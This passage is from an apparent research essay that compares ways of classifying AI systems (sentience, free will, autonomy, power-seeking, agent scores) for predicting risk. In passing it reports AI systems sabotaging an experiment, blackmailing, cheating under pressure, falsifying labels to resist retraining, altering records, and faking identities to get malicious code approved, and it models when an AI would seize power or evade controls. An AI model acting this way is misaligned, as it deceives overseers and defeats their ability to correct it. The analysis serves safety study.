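Even real care might not leave people in control. A mother gets up when her baby cries, but she doesn't let it play with knives. A maternal superintelligence might forbid people to take risks they wanted to take, or resist being switched off because it thought they needed it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and said she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Parents also often put their own children ahead of everyone else's, and an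 AI similarly devoted to one company or country could be very dangerous to the rest.

### Harm by the system and harm to it

Suppose two delivery robots run on the same formulas, but only one of them feels fear. If someone bangs a saucepan beside a short cut, both robots avoid that route afterwards, and an observer could predict their behaviour equally well without knowing which one feels fear. The noise is a nuisance to both robots, but making it is cruel only to the one that feels fear.

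Whether a system is sentient is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Grey and Segerie note that a completely unconscious system could pose risks if it could tell when people were monitoring it and adjust its behaviour. VanRullen imagines a magic wand that gives an existing AI consciousness without changing its intelligence, and argues that the AI would be no more able to wipe out humanity than before.

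The wand doesn't change the AI's abilities, but it might change the AI's goals. A newly conscious system might find its work unpleasant and want to stop. Elsewhere in the paper, VanRullen suggests that an otherwise harmless AI might turn against people because it was conscious and they mistreated it. Even then, the danger would come from a goal that behavioural tests might reveal. An AI without feelings could also acquire that goal, for example from stories about mistreated robots.

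VanRullen also suggests that consciousness might indirectly make AI safer, because sharing someone's feelings requires having feelings, and a system with empathy might be reluctant to hurt people. He says at least two companies aim to promote artificial consciousness for this reason. But he accepts that empathy may need more than consciousness, and that the main threats to human survival so far, such as nuclear weapons, have come from conscious beings.

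The other possible link is that advanced reasoning depends on the same processes as consciousness, which would make consciousness a sign of danger. Companies trying to build superintelligence would then build conscious machines, whether or not they meant to. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy". It fits rather badly with his view that today's language models are not conscious because they lack *grounding*, meaning that their words are not properly connected to perception and action. Those models can already prove difficult theorems, so if he is right that they are not conscious, at least that kind of reasoning doesn't need consciousness.

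Mistakes about consciousness could cause harm too. A user who wrongly believed that a chatbot was conscious might hurt someone for its sake. If people wrongly believed that conscious systems were not conscious, they might cause suffering on a huge scale. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks AI suffering as the most significant of the risks it considers, partly because people could copy a system as many times as they liked. According to the paper, this risk is likely to be greatest if AI is conscious and society mostly fails to recognise it.

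Nobody can reliably test a machine for consciousness, so *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes asking about *valence* instead, meaning whether a state is good or bad for the system in it. The paper finds that this doesn't work as a basis for a precautionary principle, but is promising for a strategy to avoid the risk of sentient AI. For instance, the robot's designers could make T fall faster after a bang without first settling whether the robot feels fear. This would shorten any suffering the robot might experience and help it reach its charger.

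## What difference would free will make?

Knowing that a superintelligence had free will would be of little help in judging how dangerous it was, at least on the definition of free will that suits machines best. Free will might matter more when people had to decide who was to blame for something the superintelligence had done.

People who say an AI might acquire free will may mean that nothing fixed its choices in advance, that nobody could predict them, that it would reject its programming, or that it would deserve praise and blame. Something can easily have one of these properties without another. A roulette wheel is very hard to predict but isn't to blame for anyone's losses, while a tenant who has paid the rent on time for twenty years is easy to predict and still deserves credit for paying.

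"Rejecting its programming" is also ambiguous. In *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, Florence Simon (2020) argues that robots lack free will because they can act only on what programmers put into them. In one sense this is true of every computer, because even a program that rewrites itself does so by running its code. But an AI can run its code perfectly and still act against people's instructions or intentions. Gemini 3.1 Pro went against its instructions when it sabotaged an experiment, and the CoinRun agent ran past the coin its designers wanted it to reach.

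### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) proposes that a system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires (*intentional agency*), if it could do different things (*alternative possibilities*), and if those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does (*causal control*). List wants these three conditions to match how judges use the idea of free will. Someone who plans a crime meets all three, while a sleepwalker who hurts somebody doesn't. No judge asks whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or had chosen his own upbringing.

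Some philosophers would drop the second condition. When Martin Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Catholic Church, he supposedly said that he could do no other, yet most people regard his refusal as free. List answers that Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. An AI that always refused to lie because it cared about honesty would be free in the same way.

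List uses two tests for causal control. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without the intention her arm would have stayed down, and with it she would have raised her arm in a different chair or a minute later, so the intention passes both tests. The exact pattern of neural firing in her brain fails the first test, because if it had been slightly different, she would probably still have had the intention and raised her arm.

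List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent making choices. He adapts this approach from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett sometimes wrote as if being an agent were simply a matter of being usefully predictable as one, which List thinks leaves too much to the observer. List treats a good explanation as evidence of a real capacity that the system has independently of the explanation.

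### A thermostat, a chess engine and a travel agent

A thermostat does surprisingly well on causal control. It wouldn't have switched the heating on without a low reading, and a low reading would have had the same effect in another room. List excludes it because a mechanical explanation is simpler than describing it as believing and choosing, and works just as well.

List excludes chess computers for the same reason, since an engine can be described as a fixed rule that turns each position into the next. This is less convincing. Nobody could write out such a rule position by position for a strong engine. The only short way to state it is "play the move with the highest score", which again describes the engine as having options and a goal. List mentions this objection in a footnote but doesn't answer it.

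John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought a chess program had a little free will because it considers alternatives. In *Free Will – Even for Robots* (McCarthy, 2000), he says a car has none and a human has a lot. In his later paper, *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002), free will depends on a program's internal structure. He counts a noughts-and-crosses program as having free will if it works out the result of each move, but not if it looks up the same moves in a table, although nobody could tell the two programs apart by playing against them. The difference would show if the rules changed so that three in a row lost. The first program could adapt as soon as its goal was updated, but the second would need a new table.

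Suppose a language-model agent has to get a customer from Prague to Toronto for under $900, and it books a flight through Lisbon. It appears to have a goal and several flights to choose from. To test for causal control, a researcher could change the agent's internal estimate of the Lisbon fare to $1,000 and see whether it still booked that flight. She could then reword the request or reorder the flights and check that its choice stayed the same. An agent that simply booked the first flight listed would fail this second test when the order changed.

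Experiments on current models give some support to each answer. Steering Claude's "desperate" vector changed how often it blackmailed people, so at least some easily described internal states affect what models do. But models' preferences can change with the wording of a question, which the second test is meant to detect. List accepts that whether AI systems have stable beliefs is largely an empirical question, and he does not claim that any current system has free will.

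Neuroscience News reports that the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela concluded in 2025 that generative AI meets all three conditions for free will. He examined two agents, Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", an imaginary military drone. In an interview in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explains that something has "functional" free will if observers can understand its behaviour only by assuming that it makes free choices. Voyager is the better evidence, because an author can give an imaginary drone whatever abilities suit the argument. List dislikes the word "functional", which might suggest a lesser kind of free will.

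List also says that free will comes in degrees, since systems can differ in how rich their goals are, how many options they have, and how much control they have. He doesn't think it matters that many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them, and compares them to hibernating animals. A drone that watched a coastline for months and dealt with threats nobody had specified would have more free will than a program that answers one question and stops.

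### Can a deterministic program choose?

Alternative possibilities look like the hardest condition for a computer to meet. A program run twice from exactly the same state, with the same inputs and random numbers, should do the same thing both times.

List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, a robot might want coffee, know of two cafés and not yet have decided between them. That description might fit a thousand detailed states of its circuits, 600 of which lead it to turn left and 400 to turn right. Only one turn is possible given the exact state of the circuits, but both are possible given only what the robot wants and believes. List thinks the description in terms of wants and beliefs is the one that matters for choice.

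A spinning coin also has many detailed states, some leading to heads and some to tails, but it doesn't make choices. List can reply that the coin fails his other two conditions, but we can still ask whether the robot could really have turned the other way or whether the description just left out the facts that determined its turn. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers who think free will and determinism cannot both be true say a free agent must be able to act otherwise with every physical fact unchanged. The robot doesn't meet this requirement, because rerunning its program under identical conditions would produce the same turn. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of philosophers took the opposite view, *compatibilism*, although not all of them would define alternatives as he does.

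McCarthy, also a compatibilist, defined what a part of a deterministic machine *can* do by imagining its outputs disconnected and replaced with any signals we choose. The part can bring about any result that some choice of signals would produce. In his example, one component sends the signal 2, which moves its neighbour from state 0 to state 2. If it had sent a 1, the neighbour would have gone to state 1. So the component can put its neighbour in state 1 but doesn't, even though every step is fixed.

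Others have looked for free will in randomness. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) ties it to the ability to switch at random away from a predictable choice. Language models already do something similar. A user can adjust a model's *temperature* (T), a setting that raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives "train" a probability of 70%, "plane" 20% and "coach" 10%, it picks "train" about 91% of the time at T = 0.5, but only about 52% at T = 2. It would be odd to think that raising the temperature gave the model more free will. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) says that such randomness makes a model's output less certain without making the model its author.

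In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) allows that a person could have free will in a universe governed by mathematical laws, but not if someone could build a machine that predicted all her choices at least as well as physics predicts radioactive decay. By that standard, an ordinary AI program would seem to lack free will, because its owner could copy it and run the copy first to see what it would do. Copying is also useful for safety, because developers can test a copy of an AI in a situation before the original faces it, provided that they can foresee the situation.

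### Accounts that demand more

In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, the biologist Keith Farnsworth (2017) argues that free will requires a self that does the choosing. He thinks this self must be a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts exist only because the whole does. A bacterium qualifies because it makes its own parts out of simple molecules, but a Mars rover doesn't, because people gathered its materials, assembled it and gave it its goals. Farnsworth suggests that the rover together with its design team might qualify. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) similarly argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents, and explains the individuality of living things by how they make themselves.

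On Farnsworth's account, fairly simple organisms that can learn may have free will, while an AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis has none. Free will in his sense is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous something is. The condition behind it still matters, because an AI that could mine its own materials and build its own chips would no longer depend on people, and they could not stop it by cutting off its supplies.

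Keshet instead argues that responsibility requires commitment. A responsible agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's sentences. A model might generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises and later a justification for breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two.

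Keshet writes that models learn to predict the next word of existing text and sample their own outputs only after training. This describes the first stage of training well, but developers now also train most leading models by reinforcement learning, in which a model samples outputs during training and is rewarded based on them. Keshet adds that models do not respond to reasons. But in the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude's judgements changed greatly when the researchers changed the consequences of those judgements. Keshet could reply that Claude still did not treat those consequences as reasons of its own, but behaviour can't reveal whether it did, so an observer trying to predict the model could ignore this objection.

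*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, accepts his conditions as necessary but argues that they establish only "functional autonomy". It argues that strong free will would also require a system to revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values, and that this is impossible without consciousness and emotions such as resentment. The ability to revise ultimate goals would affect predictions of a system's behaviour, but it is doubtful that this ability requires consciousness. In Häggström's story, a paperclip maximiser gave up its goal in exchange for a mountain of paperclips, and it did not need to feel anything to do so.

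### If nobody has free will

Sceptics think that the free will described in all these accounts doesn't exist. Farnsworth summarises the philosopher Galen Strawson's "Basic Argument", which holds that what an agent does depends on what it is like, so to be ultimately responsible for its actions it would have to have made itself. But how it made itself would depend on what it was already like, which it would also have to be responsible for, and so on without end. On this view neither an AI nor its programmer is any freer than a thermostat, so free will doesn't distinguish any of them from the others.

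In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that we cannot explain what people do without assuming that they have free will. Economists, historians and courts all assume that people choose between options, and would have to rethink their work from the start if they dropped that assumption. That is a good reason to keep talking about choices, but a sceptic about free will can agree and still deny that anyone deserves to suffer for a bad choice.

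*What Does “Free Will” Mean?* replies to the sceptic Robert Sapolsky, who thinks free will requires complete independence from influences beyond our control. The researchers described five people acting under outside influences to 197 Americans. Most participants said that a person still had free will when the influence was preferences, genes, brain function or advertising. They denied it only when someone had given the person a drug that caused obedience. This suggests that Sapolsky's standard is not the ordinary one, though it doesn't refute his view of how the world works. It is unclear how the participants would judge an AI, because training a model to follow instructions resembles an upbringing in some ways and the drug in others.

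### Would a free machine be capricious?

Free will in List's sense makes a system easier to explain. For example, List avoids alcohol, so his friends can predict that he won't order it at a restaurant, but he still chooses freely. If an AI's goals and beliefs control what it does, anyone who knows them has a good guide to its behaviour. List thinks the demand for explainable AI is a reason to build systems that meet his conditions.

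A superintelligence with free will could still be dangerous, because the conditions for free will do not specify its goals. It might reliably cure diseases or cause them. A system without free will can also be dangerous. A script that launches a missile whenever a sensor reads above a certain level considers no alternatives, but it could kill many people if the sensor failed.

McCarthy's version of free will comes closer to a known risk, that of AI seeking power. He wanted robots to notice when they had too few options and to arrange to have more next time. He called one situation at least as free as another if the agent can achieve in the first every result it could achieve with a single action in the second. This closely resembles Tarsney's idea of an option that gives an agent more power, which agents with unknown goals would choose more often than not. So an ability that McCarthy thought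 would make robots useful could also lead them to seek power. McCarthy noted that people sometimes prefer fewer choices, as when they promise to love until death, but he found it too difficult to say exactly when.

### Foreseeing the win

A superintelligence could be very hard to predict without being random or free, because it was better at its task than the people watching. McCarthy notes that an ordinary human player watching a chess program may be able to rule out only the obviously disastrous moves, and not predict which of two good ones the program will play.

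Suppose that this player can always narrow the program's next move down to two, each equally likely. Her chance of correctly naming all of its next 40 moves is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. She may nevertheless be almost certain who will win. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If the program is rated 800 points above its opponent, its expected score is about 0.99. She can't do much better with its moves, because anyone who could reliably name them would be able to play as well as the program does.

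When a game-playing program's skill makes its moves hard to predict, the result can still be easier to predict than in a game between equals. If the program played a random legal move every third turn, its moves would be even harder to predict, but it would also lose many more games, so the result would be less certain.

The forecast depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. Someone who bet on the father in Gros's example would lose, because he was trying to let his daughter win. The forecast also requires that winning be possible, and some contests end in a draw however clever one side is. People know much less about the goals of a superintelligence than about those of a chess program, and the world has no fixed list of legal moves. Even a correct forecast would have limited use, because a player who knows she will lose still doesn't know which move to guard against. The makers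 of a superintelligence that opposed them might be in the same position.

### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to arrange gas-safety inspections. The AI forges a certificate to meet a deadline, and a tenant dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. Whether the AI had free will might seem to matter in deciding who is at fault.

List thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to think morally. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but people don't hold them morally responsible. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, suggests that consciousness is also necessary, since it seems irrational to praise or censure something that can't feel pride or shame. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, which here would include the AI's developer and the letting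 agency.

Talk of free will in AI could excuse developers from blame. Neuroscience News lists among the implications of Martela's work that moral accountability may shift from developers to AI agents. But Martela himself gives a reason to resist that shift. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave. If an AI had learned from its developer that deadlines matter more than honesty, that would be a reason to blame the developer more.

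List compares AI systems with corporations, which he thinks can also meet his three conditions. The comparison suggests that one party can become responsible without relieving another of responsibility. If a company poisons a river, a court can both fine the company and convict a manager. But a company has money to pay the fine, while an AI agent usually owns nothing, so blaming the agent alone would leave the tenant's family without compensation.

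*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The designer might not be to blame for a particular act she couldn't foresee, but she would still be responsible for releasing an agent that could change itself in ways she couldn't foresee.

People could also judge what the AI did without deciding whether it had free will. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separate an agent's morality from its responsibility. They call an agent good if all its actions stay within a set limit and evil if any action crosses it, even if the agent has no free will or mental states. An inspector could use this standard to withdraw the certificate-forging AI from service without excusing anyone.

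Blaming the AI might still help train it. McCarthy thought one might praise a robot simply to get it to do more of the same. Brian Tomasik imagines a robot called Willy, who stops breaking a cookie jar because he expects a scolding. The experimenter then goes away for about a week and leaves him alone with the jar. If only the expected scolding stopped him, he might break the jar again. A developer who must pay for whatever a robot breaks has a reason to train it to behave well when nobody is there.

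## Which distinctions help to predict behaviour and risk?

The most helpful things to know about a system are whether it has goals that outlast its current task and what it is able and allowed to affect. Knowing whether it is conscious helps much less.

There is no agreed way to judge such distinctions, but three tests seem reasonable: whether anyone can check which side of the distinction a system falls on, whether the answer changes what we should expect the system to do, and whether it changes what people should do about the system. A distinction can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, nobody can yet check whether a machine is sentient, but if it were, people would have a reason not to hurt it.

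### Able and motivated to outwit people

In *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, Joshua Fox asks which kind of AI people should worry about. He says he used to define superintelligence as AI that far outdoes humans in all areas, mainly because that was convenient. He then considers eight criteria and keeps one, that the AI is "able and motivated to outwit humans".

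Fox sets human likeness aside because the world already has billions of humans, and a few more human-like minds would only extend existing trends. He also sets consciousness aside, because a machine about to cure ageing or turn the solar system into a computer matters whether or not it is conscious. A dangerous machine need not be general either, since it could turn everything into paperclips without understanding how to make a cheesecake. Self-improvement matters only for the level of ability it produces. An AI that improved itself but stopped below human level would not be a worry, while one that engineers built far above human level would be, even if it could never improve itself.

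A machine can stop people from getting what they want without outwitting them. An automated airport train will take a passenger to Terminal 2 even if she wants to go to Terminal 1. Fox doesn't count this as outwitting her, because the train isn't achieving complex goals in a complex environment.

Fox's criterion affects what we should expect from a system, but only the ability part is easy to test. Evaluators can count how often a system gets a forbidden action past a monitor. Motivation is harder to test, because a system that wanted to outwit its evaluators would have a reason to hide it. The criterion also excludes a system that could outwit people but has no inclination to, even though a criminal could use such a system against others. It is therefore better to treat ability and motivation separately. People can respond to a worrying ability by restricting access to the system, and to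 a worrying motivation by changing how they train it.

### Levels and kinds of mind

In *Kinds of Minds*, J. Storrs Hall classifies AI with Greek prefixes, four of which indicate a level of ability: *hypohuman* AI is below human level, *diahuman* AI is crossing the human range, *epihuman* AI is just above it and *hyperhuman* AI is far above it. Hall compares epihuman AI to a hundred copies of each of the ten smartest people you know, without their egos. He thinks such an AI could earn $100 million or more but could not take over an established industry. A hyperhuman AI would be like a thousand epihuman ones working as a single mind, or about a million very bright people. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to beat tens of thousands of experts, falls between epihuman and hyperhuman.

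Hall's other two prefixes describe a kind of mind and can apply at any level. *Parahuman* AI is built to work closely with people. *Allohuman* AI has senses, ways of communicating or motivations that differ from ours, and might resemble Mr Spock or an intelligent ant. A parahuman AI could be an endlessly patient teacher, but an advertiser could use the same understanding of people to build what Hall calls an "individualized artificial con man".

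Hall's levels are a fair guide to a system's capabilities but a very poor guide to its behaviour. Hall avoids the question of motivation for epihuman AI by comparing it to a thousand brilliant people without egos. If those people all wanted to be in charge, they would behave quite differently. "Allohuman" comes closer to describing motivation, but it means only that a system may want different things from us, which rules out very little. Hall ends by asking what a hyperhuman AI will want.

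### How much people let a system do

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, also describe six levels of autonomy. At level 0 people use no AI. Above that, AI acts as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and, at level 5, a fully autonomous agent. The risks differ by level. People who use AI as a tool may lose their skills, and people who consult it may trust it too much. An AI expert that leads the work could put many people out of a job. Misalignment and the concentration of power become risks at level 5.

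Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. A hospital, for example, could use a highly capable system only to look up references. They also note that greater capability can reduce some risks, since a more expert system is less likely to carry out a task incorrectly.

Autonomy is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can find out whether a person has to approve each action. But an agent's rating depends on the scale used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales based on how the agent performs tasks, on the agent's role and on the user's role. If a programming agent works alone all night and a programmer reviews its changes every morning, the agent might score high on a scale based on how it performs tasks and much lower on one based on the programmer's role.

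People can also give a system more autonomy than it can handle. Morris and colleagues thought higher levels of autonomy might work well only if the AI knew when to ask for help. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send emails, run commands and manage files by themselves, but cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them or when they should defer to their owner. A regulator who looked only at how independently agents work would miss whether they hand over tasks they can't do or carry on regardless.

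### When would seeking power make sense?

A system can be autonomous without seeking more power. To identify systems that might seek it, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) combines three properties. *Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means that it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is good enough for the system to work out what would happen if it got more computing power or stopped people from turning it off.

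AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it chose its words to further some objective. But a system that can only answer questions might have all three of Carlsmith's properties. Carlsmith doesn't require general intelligence or a single lifelong goal. Nor does the system have to plan exactly as people do, as long as it comes close enough for the same predictions to work.

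Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because it makes harm much harder to contain. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. An AI that does not seek power can still cause a lot of damage, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. This is a good reason to treat AIs that seek power differently from those that don't, but it is less clear that anyone could tell them apart in time. Carlsmith accepts that it may be hard to know whether a system is engaging in agentic planning, and thinks unclear concepts in this area are among the most likely ways that arguments like his could mislead.

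Even a system with all three properties might not seek power. Carlsmith (2025) adds that it must care about what happens over a long enough period. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a programming task may not have time to benefit from hacking into more computers. Seeking power must also look better to the AI than its best alternative. That depends on how satisfied it would be without the power, how much it wants the power, how much it minds what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be.

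Suppose an AI values obeying people at 80, seizing power at 100, and trying but failing at 0, and that its dislike of lying takes 5 points off any attempt. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* − 5, which is more than 80 only if *p* is above 85%. Better security might reduce the chance of success to 50%, making an attempt worth only 45. Or developers might train the AI to value obedience at 96, which is more than the 95 that an attempt would be worth even if it were certain to succeed. Carlsmith calls the first approach *option control* and the second *motivation control*, and thinks combining them deserves more attention.

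Option control stops working if the AI is so powerful that almost any method would succeed. It could then choose a method that didn't involve lying, and the attempt would be worth nearly 100. Since obedience is worth only 96, the AI would seize power, although the same motivation prevented this before.

### Four scores for an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is how far an agent can act without outside direction. *Efficacy* combines how much it can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical or within its reach only through people. *Goal complexity* concerns how well it can break down and balance difficult aims, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle. They give these examples:

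| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude the same score for autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game. An overall score for "agency" would hide this difference. The dimensions also require different precautions. A highly autonomous agent may need constant monitoring, while one with high efficacy needs stricter safety requirements. Complex goals make it harder to verify that an agent is doing what people want, and a very general agent may need rules that cover several industries. A model's scores can change when it gets new tools, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing agents regularly.

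The main weakness for predicting behaviour is that none of the scores records what an agent's goal is. A paperclip maximiser that pursued its one goal through a long series of steps might get a 2 for goal complexity, the same as AlphaGo. The efficacy scale also ranks influence through people below physical control. A superintelligent adviser that reshaped the world entirely through people who followed its advice would get a 4, no more than a self-driving car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these values as rough guides and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might also need to count.

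### Legal agents and moral agents

Fourie classifies agents as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A legal agent can create rights and duties through its own actions, so having legal rights isn't enough to be one. Young children, for example, have legal rights but generally can't enter into contracts. A company is uncontroversially a collective, legal, non-human agent. Treating a single AI system as a legal agent is controversial, and Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI qualifies as a moral agent.

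This typology is not much help in predicting behaviour, because declaring an AI to be a legal agent would not change the AI's goals. It could help people decide what to do after an accident. Fourie proposes that legal agency could supplement the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it. But legal agency could also create a risk, because an AI that could own property and sign contracts would have more ways to pursue whatever goals it had.

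### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence. They think the idea of superintelligence is incoherent once one separates capability from power. They would control AI with measures such as audits, circuit breakers and limits on what each system can access. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, and that such controls would be enough if the AI had the wrong goals.

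Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate intelligence from agency, resources, authority and coordination. A model that can only describe an operation becomes more powerful when someone connects it to a service that can carry out the operation, though its intelligence stays the same. More resources can increase the danger, but they can also help people verify a system's work. Formal authority can be misleading, because if a doctor approves every recommendation without reading it, the system is in effect making her decisions, whatever the hospital's rules are.

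The distinction between intelligence and power is probably the easiest to check, because an inspector can list the accounts, money and machines that a system can use. The list also shows what people could take away from the system, but it may not stay accurate. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* compares a capable agent to an employee who has full administrator access but uses it only for a few routine tasks. It warns that permissions and monitoring cannot be guaranteed to keep such an agent to those tasks.

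A clever system might also use its intelligence to obtain access or authority that nobody gave it. Mythos 5 attempted this when it created fake identities to get a person to approve malicious code. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence and power are different, but superintelligence is still a coherent concept. Bostrom defines it only by cognitive performance and leaves open how much power that performance would bring.

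### Six versions of one medical system

Suppose a hospital group has a system that outperforms every medical research organisation, and wants to use it to find a treatment for a drug-resistant infection. The system could come in six versions, all equally capable and all connected to the group's records, laboratory and ordering software.

The version with no goals estimates how likely each drug is to work, and supplies are ordered only if people or other software act on its answers. The version with an assigned goal is told to find a treatment by June. It plans experiments, orders supplies and stops when it has finished. The version with a persistent goal tries to reduce deaths from infection whatever anyone asks it to do next. The other three versions each add one feature to the assigned-goal version: functional emotions, sentience, or free will in List's sense (acting on goals and beliefs,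 with real options and control over the result).

In the table, "E" marks entries supported by experiments or incidents with existing systems, and "A" marks entries supported only by argument. Even the "E" entries are extrapolations, since nobody has tested a superintelligence.

| Version | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control | Harm to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goals | Answers dangerous questions for anyone with access (A) | People may act on a wrong answer (A) | Unlikely unless someone builds an agent around it (A) | No goals to frustrate (A) |
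| Assigned goal | Can carry out harmful orders itself (E) | May act without noticing its limits (E) | May deceive people to finish the task (E) | Stopping it frustrates a goal, which may not matter (A) |
| Persistent goal | May refuse harmful orders (E) | Its goal may not be the intended one (E) | May resist correction (E) and gather power for later (A) | Retraining may frustrate a lasting goal (A) |
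| Functional emotions | People could exploit its alarm or urgency (A) | May take bad short cuts under pressure (E) | May threaten people more often (E) | No added harm if it feels nothing (A) |
| Sentience | No direct change (A) | No direct change (A) | No direct change unless feelings alter its goals (A) | It could suffer (A) |
| Free will | Could refuse, depending on its goals (A) | Its choices may be easier to explain (A) | Depends on its goals (A) | No added harm if it feels nothing (A) |

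Giving the system a goal changes what the hospital has to check. Staff can review an estimate before anyone acts on it, but an agent might have ordered forty experiments by the time they look. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore argues that evaluators of such systems need to examine the whole path from decision to action, not just a single output. There is fairly direct evidence that an assigned goal can lead to harm, since DeepSeek V4's altered records and Mythos 5's deception both served assigned tasks.

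The difference between an assigned and a persistent goal would be clearest if the hospital cancelled the project in May. Both versions might have a reason to object, because neither has found a treatment. But a two-year plan to take over other hospitals' laboratories could be very useful only to the system that wants to prevent deaths from infection indefinitely, since the other cares only about meeting a deadline in June. The hospital could reduce this risk by giving the system short tasks, provided that training had not also given it a longer-term goal.

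A persistent goal could also protect people. A system that cared about patients might refuse to help a terrorist design a pathogen, whereas one that pursued any assigned goal might help. But the same goal could make the system resist retraining. The Claude models' false labels in the labelling experiment are good evidence that a model can protect a kind of behaviour it was trained to show, but they fall far short of showing that a superintelligence would seize power to do so.

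Functional emotions might matter most when an AI system is close to a deadline. Steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat more often, and a medical AI in a similar state might falsify the results of a trial. A hospital using the system could monitor for that state or extend the deadline.

If the system might be sentient, the hospital would have a separate reason to avoid putting it in such a state. Carlsmith suggests that planning and strategic awareness may accompany whatever makes a system deserve moral concern. If so, the versions with goals might deserve some concern even if nobody had deliberately made them sentient.

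Free will in List's sense helps least with prediction, because the version with assigned goals may already have it. That version compares several experiments, could order any of them, and chooses one because of what it believes about the infection. The hospital would still need to know its goals to predict whether it would run a dangerous experiment.

Changing the system's access would make more difference than adding sentience or free will. If the hospital disconnected the ordering software, a mistaken order would harm nobody unless a staff member carried it out. A version with a persistent goal would have to persuade someone to act for it. A very persuasive superintelligence might have little difficulty doing that, so the hospital would need to control who could talk to the system as well as what it could order.

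## Do disagreements about AI risk come from different definitions?

As far as anyone has measured, disagreements about AI risk mostly don't come from different definitions. Experts who disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity usually differ over what will happen and what would cause it. Although a dispute about words can look like one about causes, experts who accept the same definition of AGI still disagree about whether AI would have goals of its own.

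### Where podcast guests part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, except two that were unavailable. The podcast is a series of long interviews that often cover AI, and these episodes date from April 2018 to March 2026. The study used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then to break each summary into conclusions and supporting premises.

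The researchers found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. They then used the models to classify the other 9,182 pairs by whether one speaker could hold both conclusions. In 7,526 pairs, the classification was that one speaker could not.

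The models then found conflicting premises in 7,477 of those pairs. They classified a disagreement as a "root" if it would remain after any other disagreement was settled. The table gives averages across the pairs.

| Type of premise | What it states | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
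| Factual | What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
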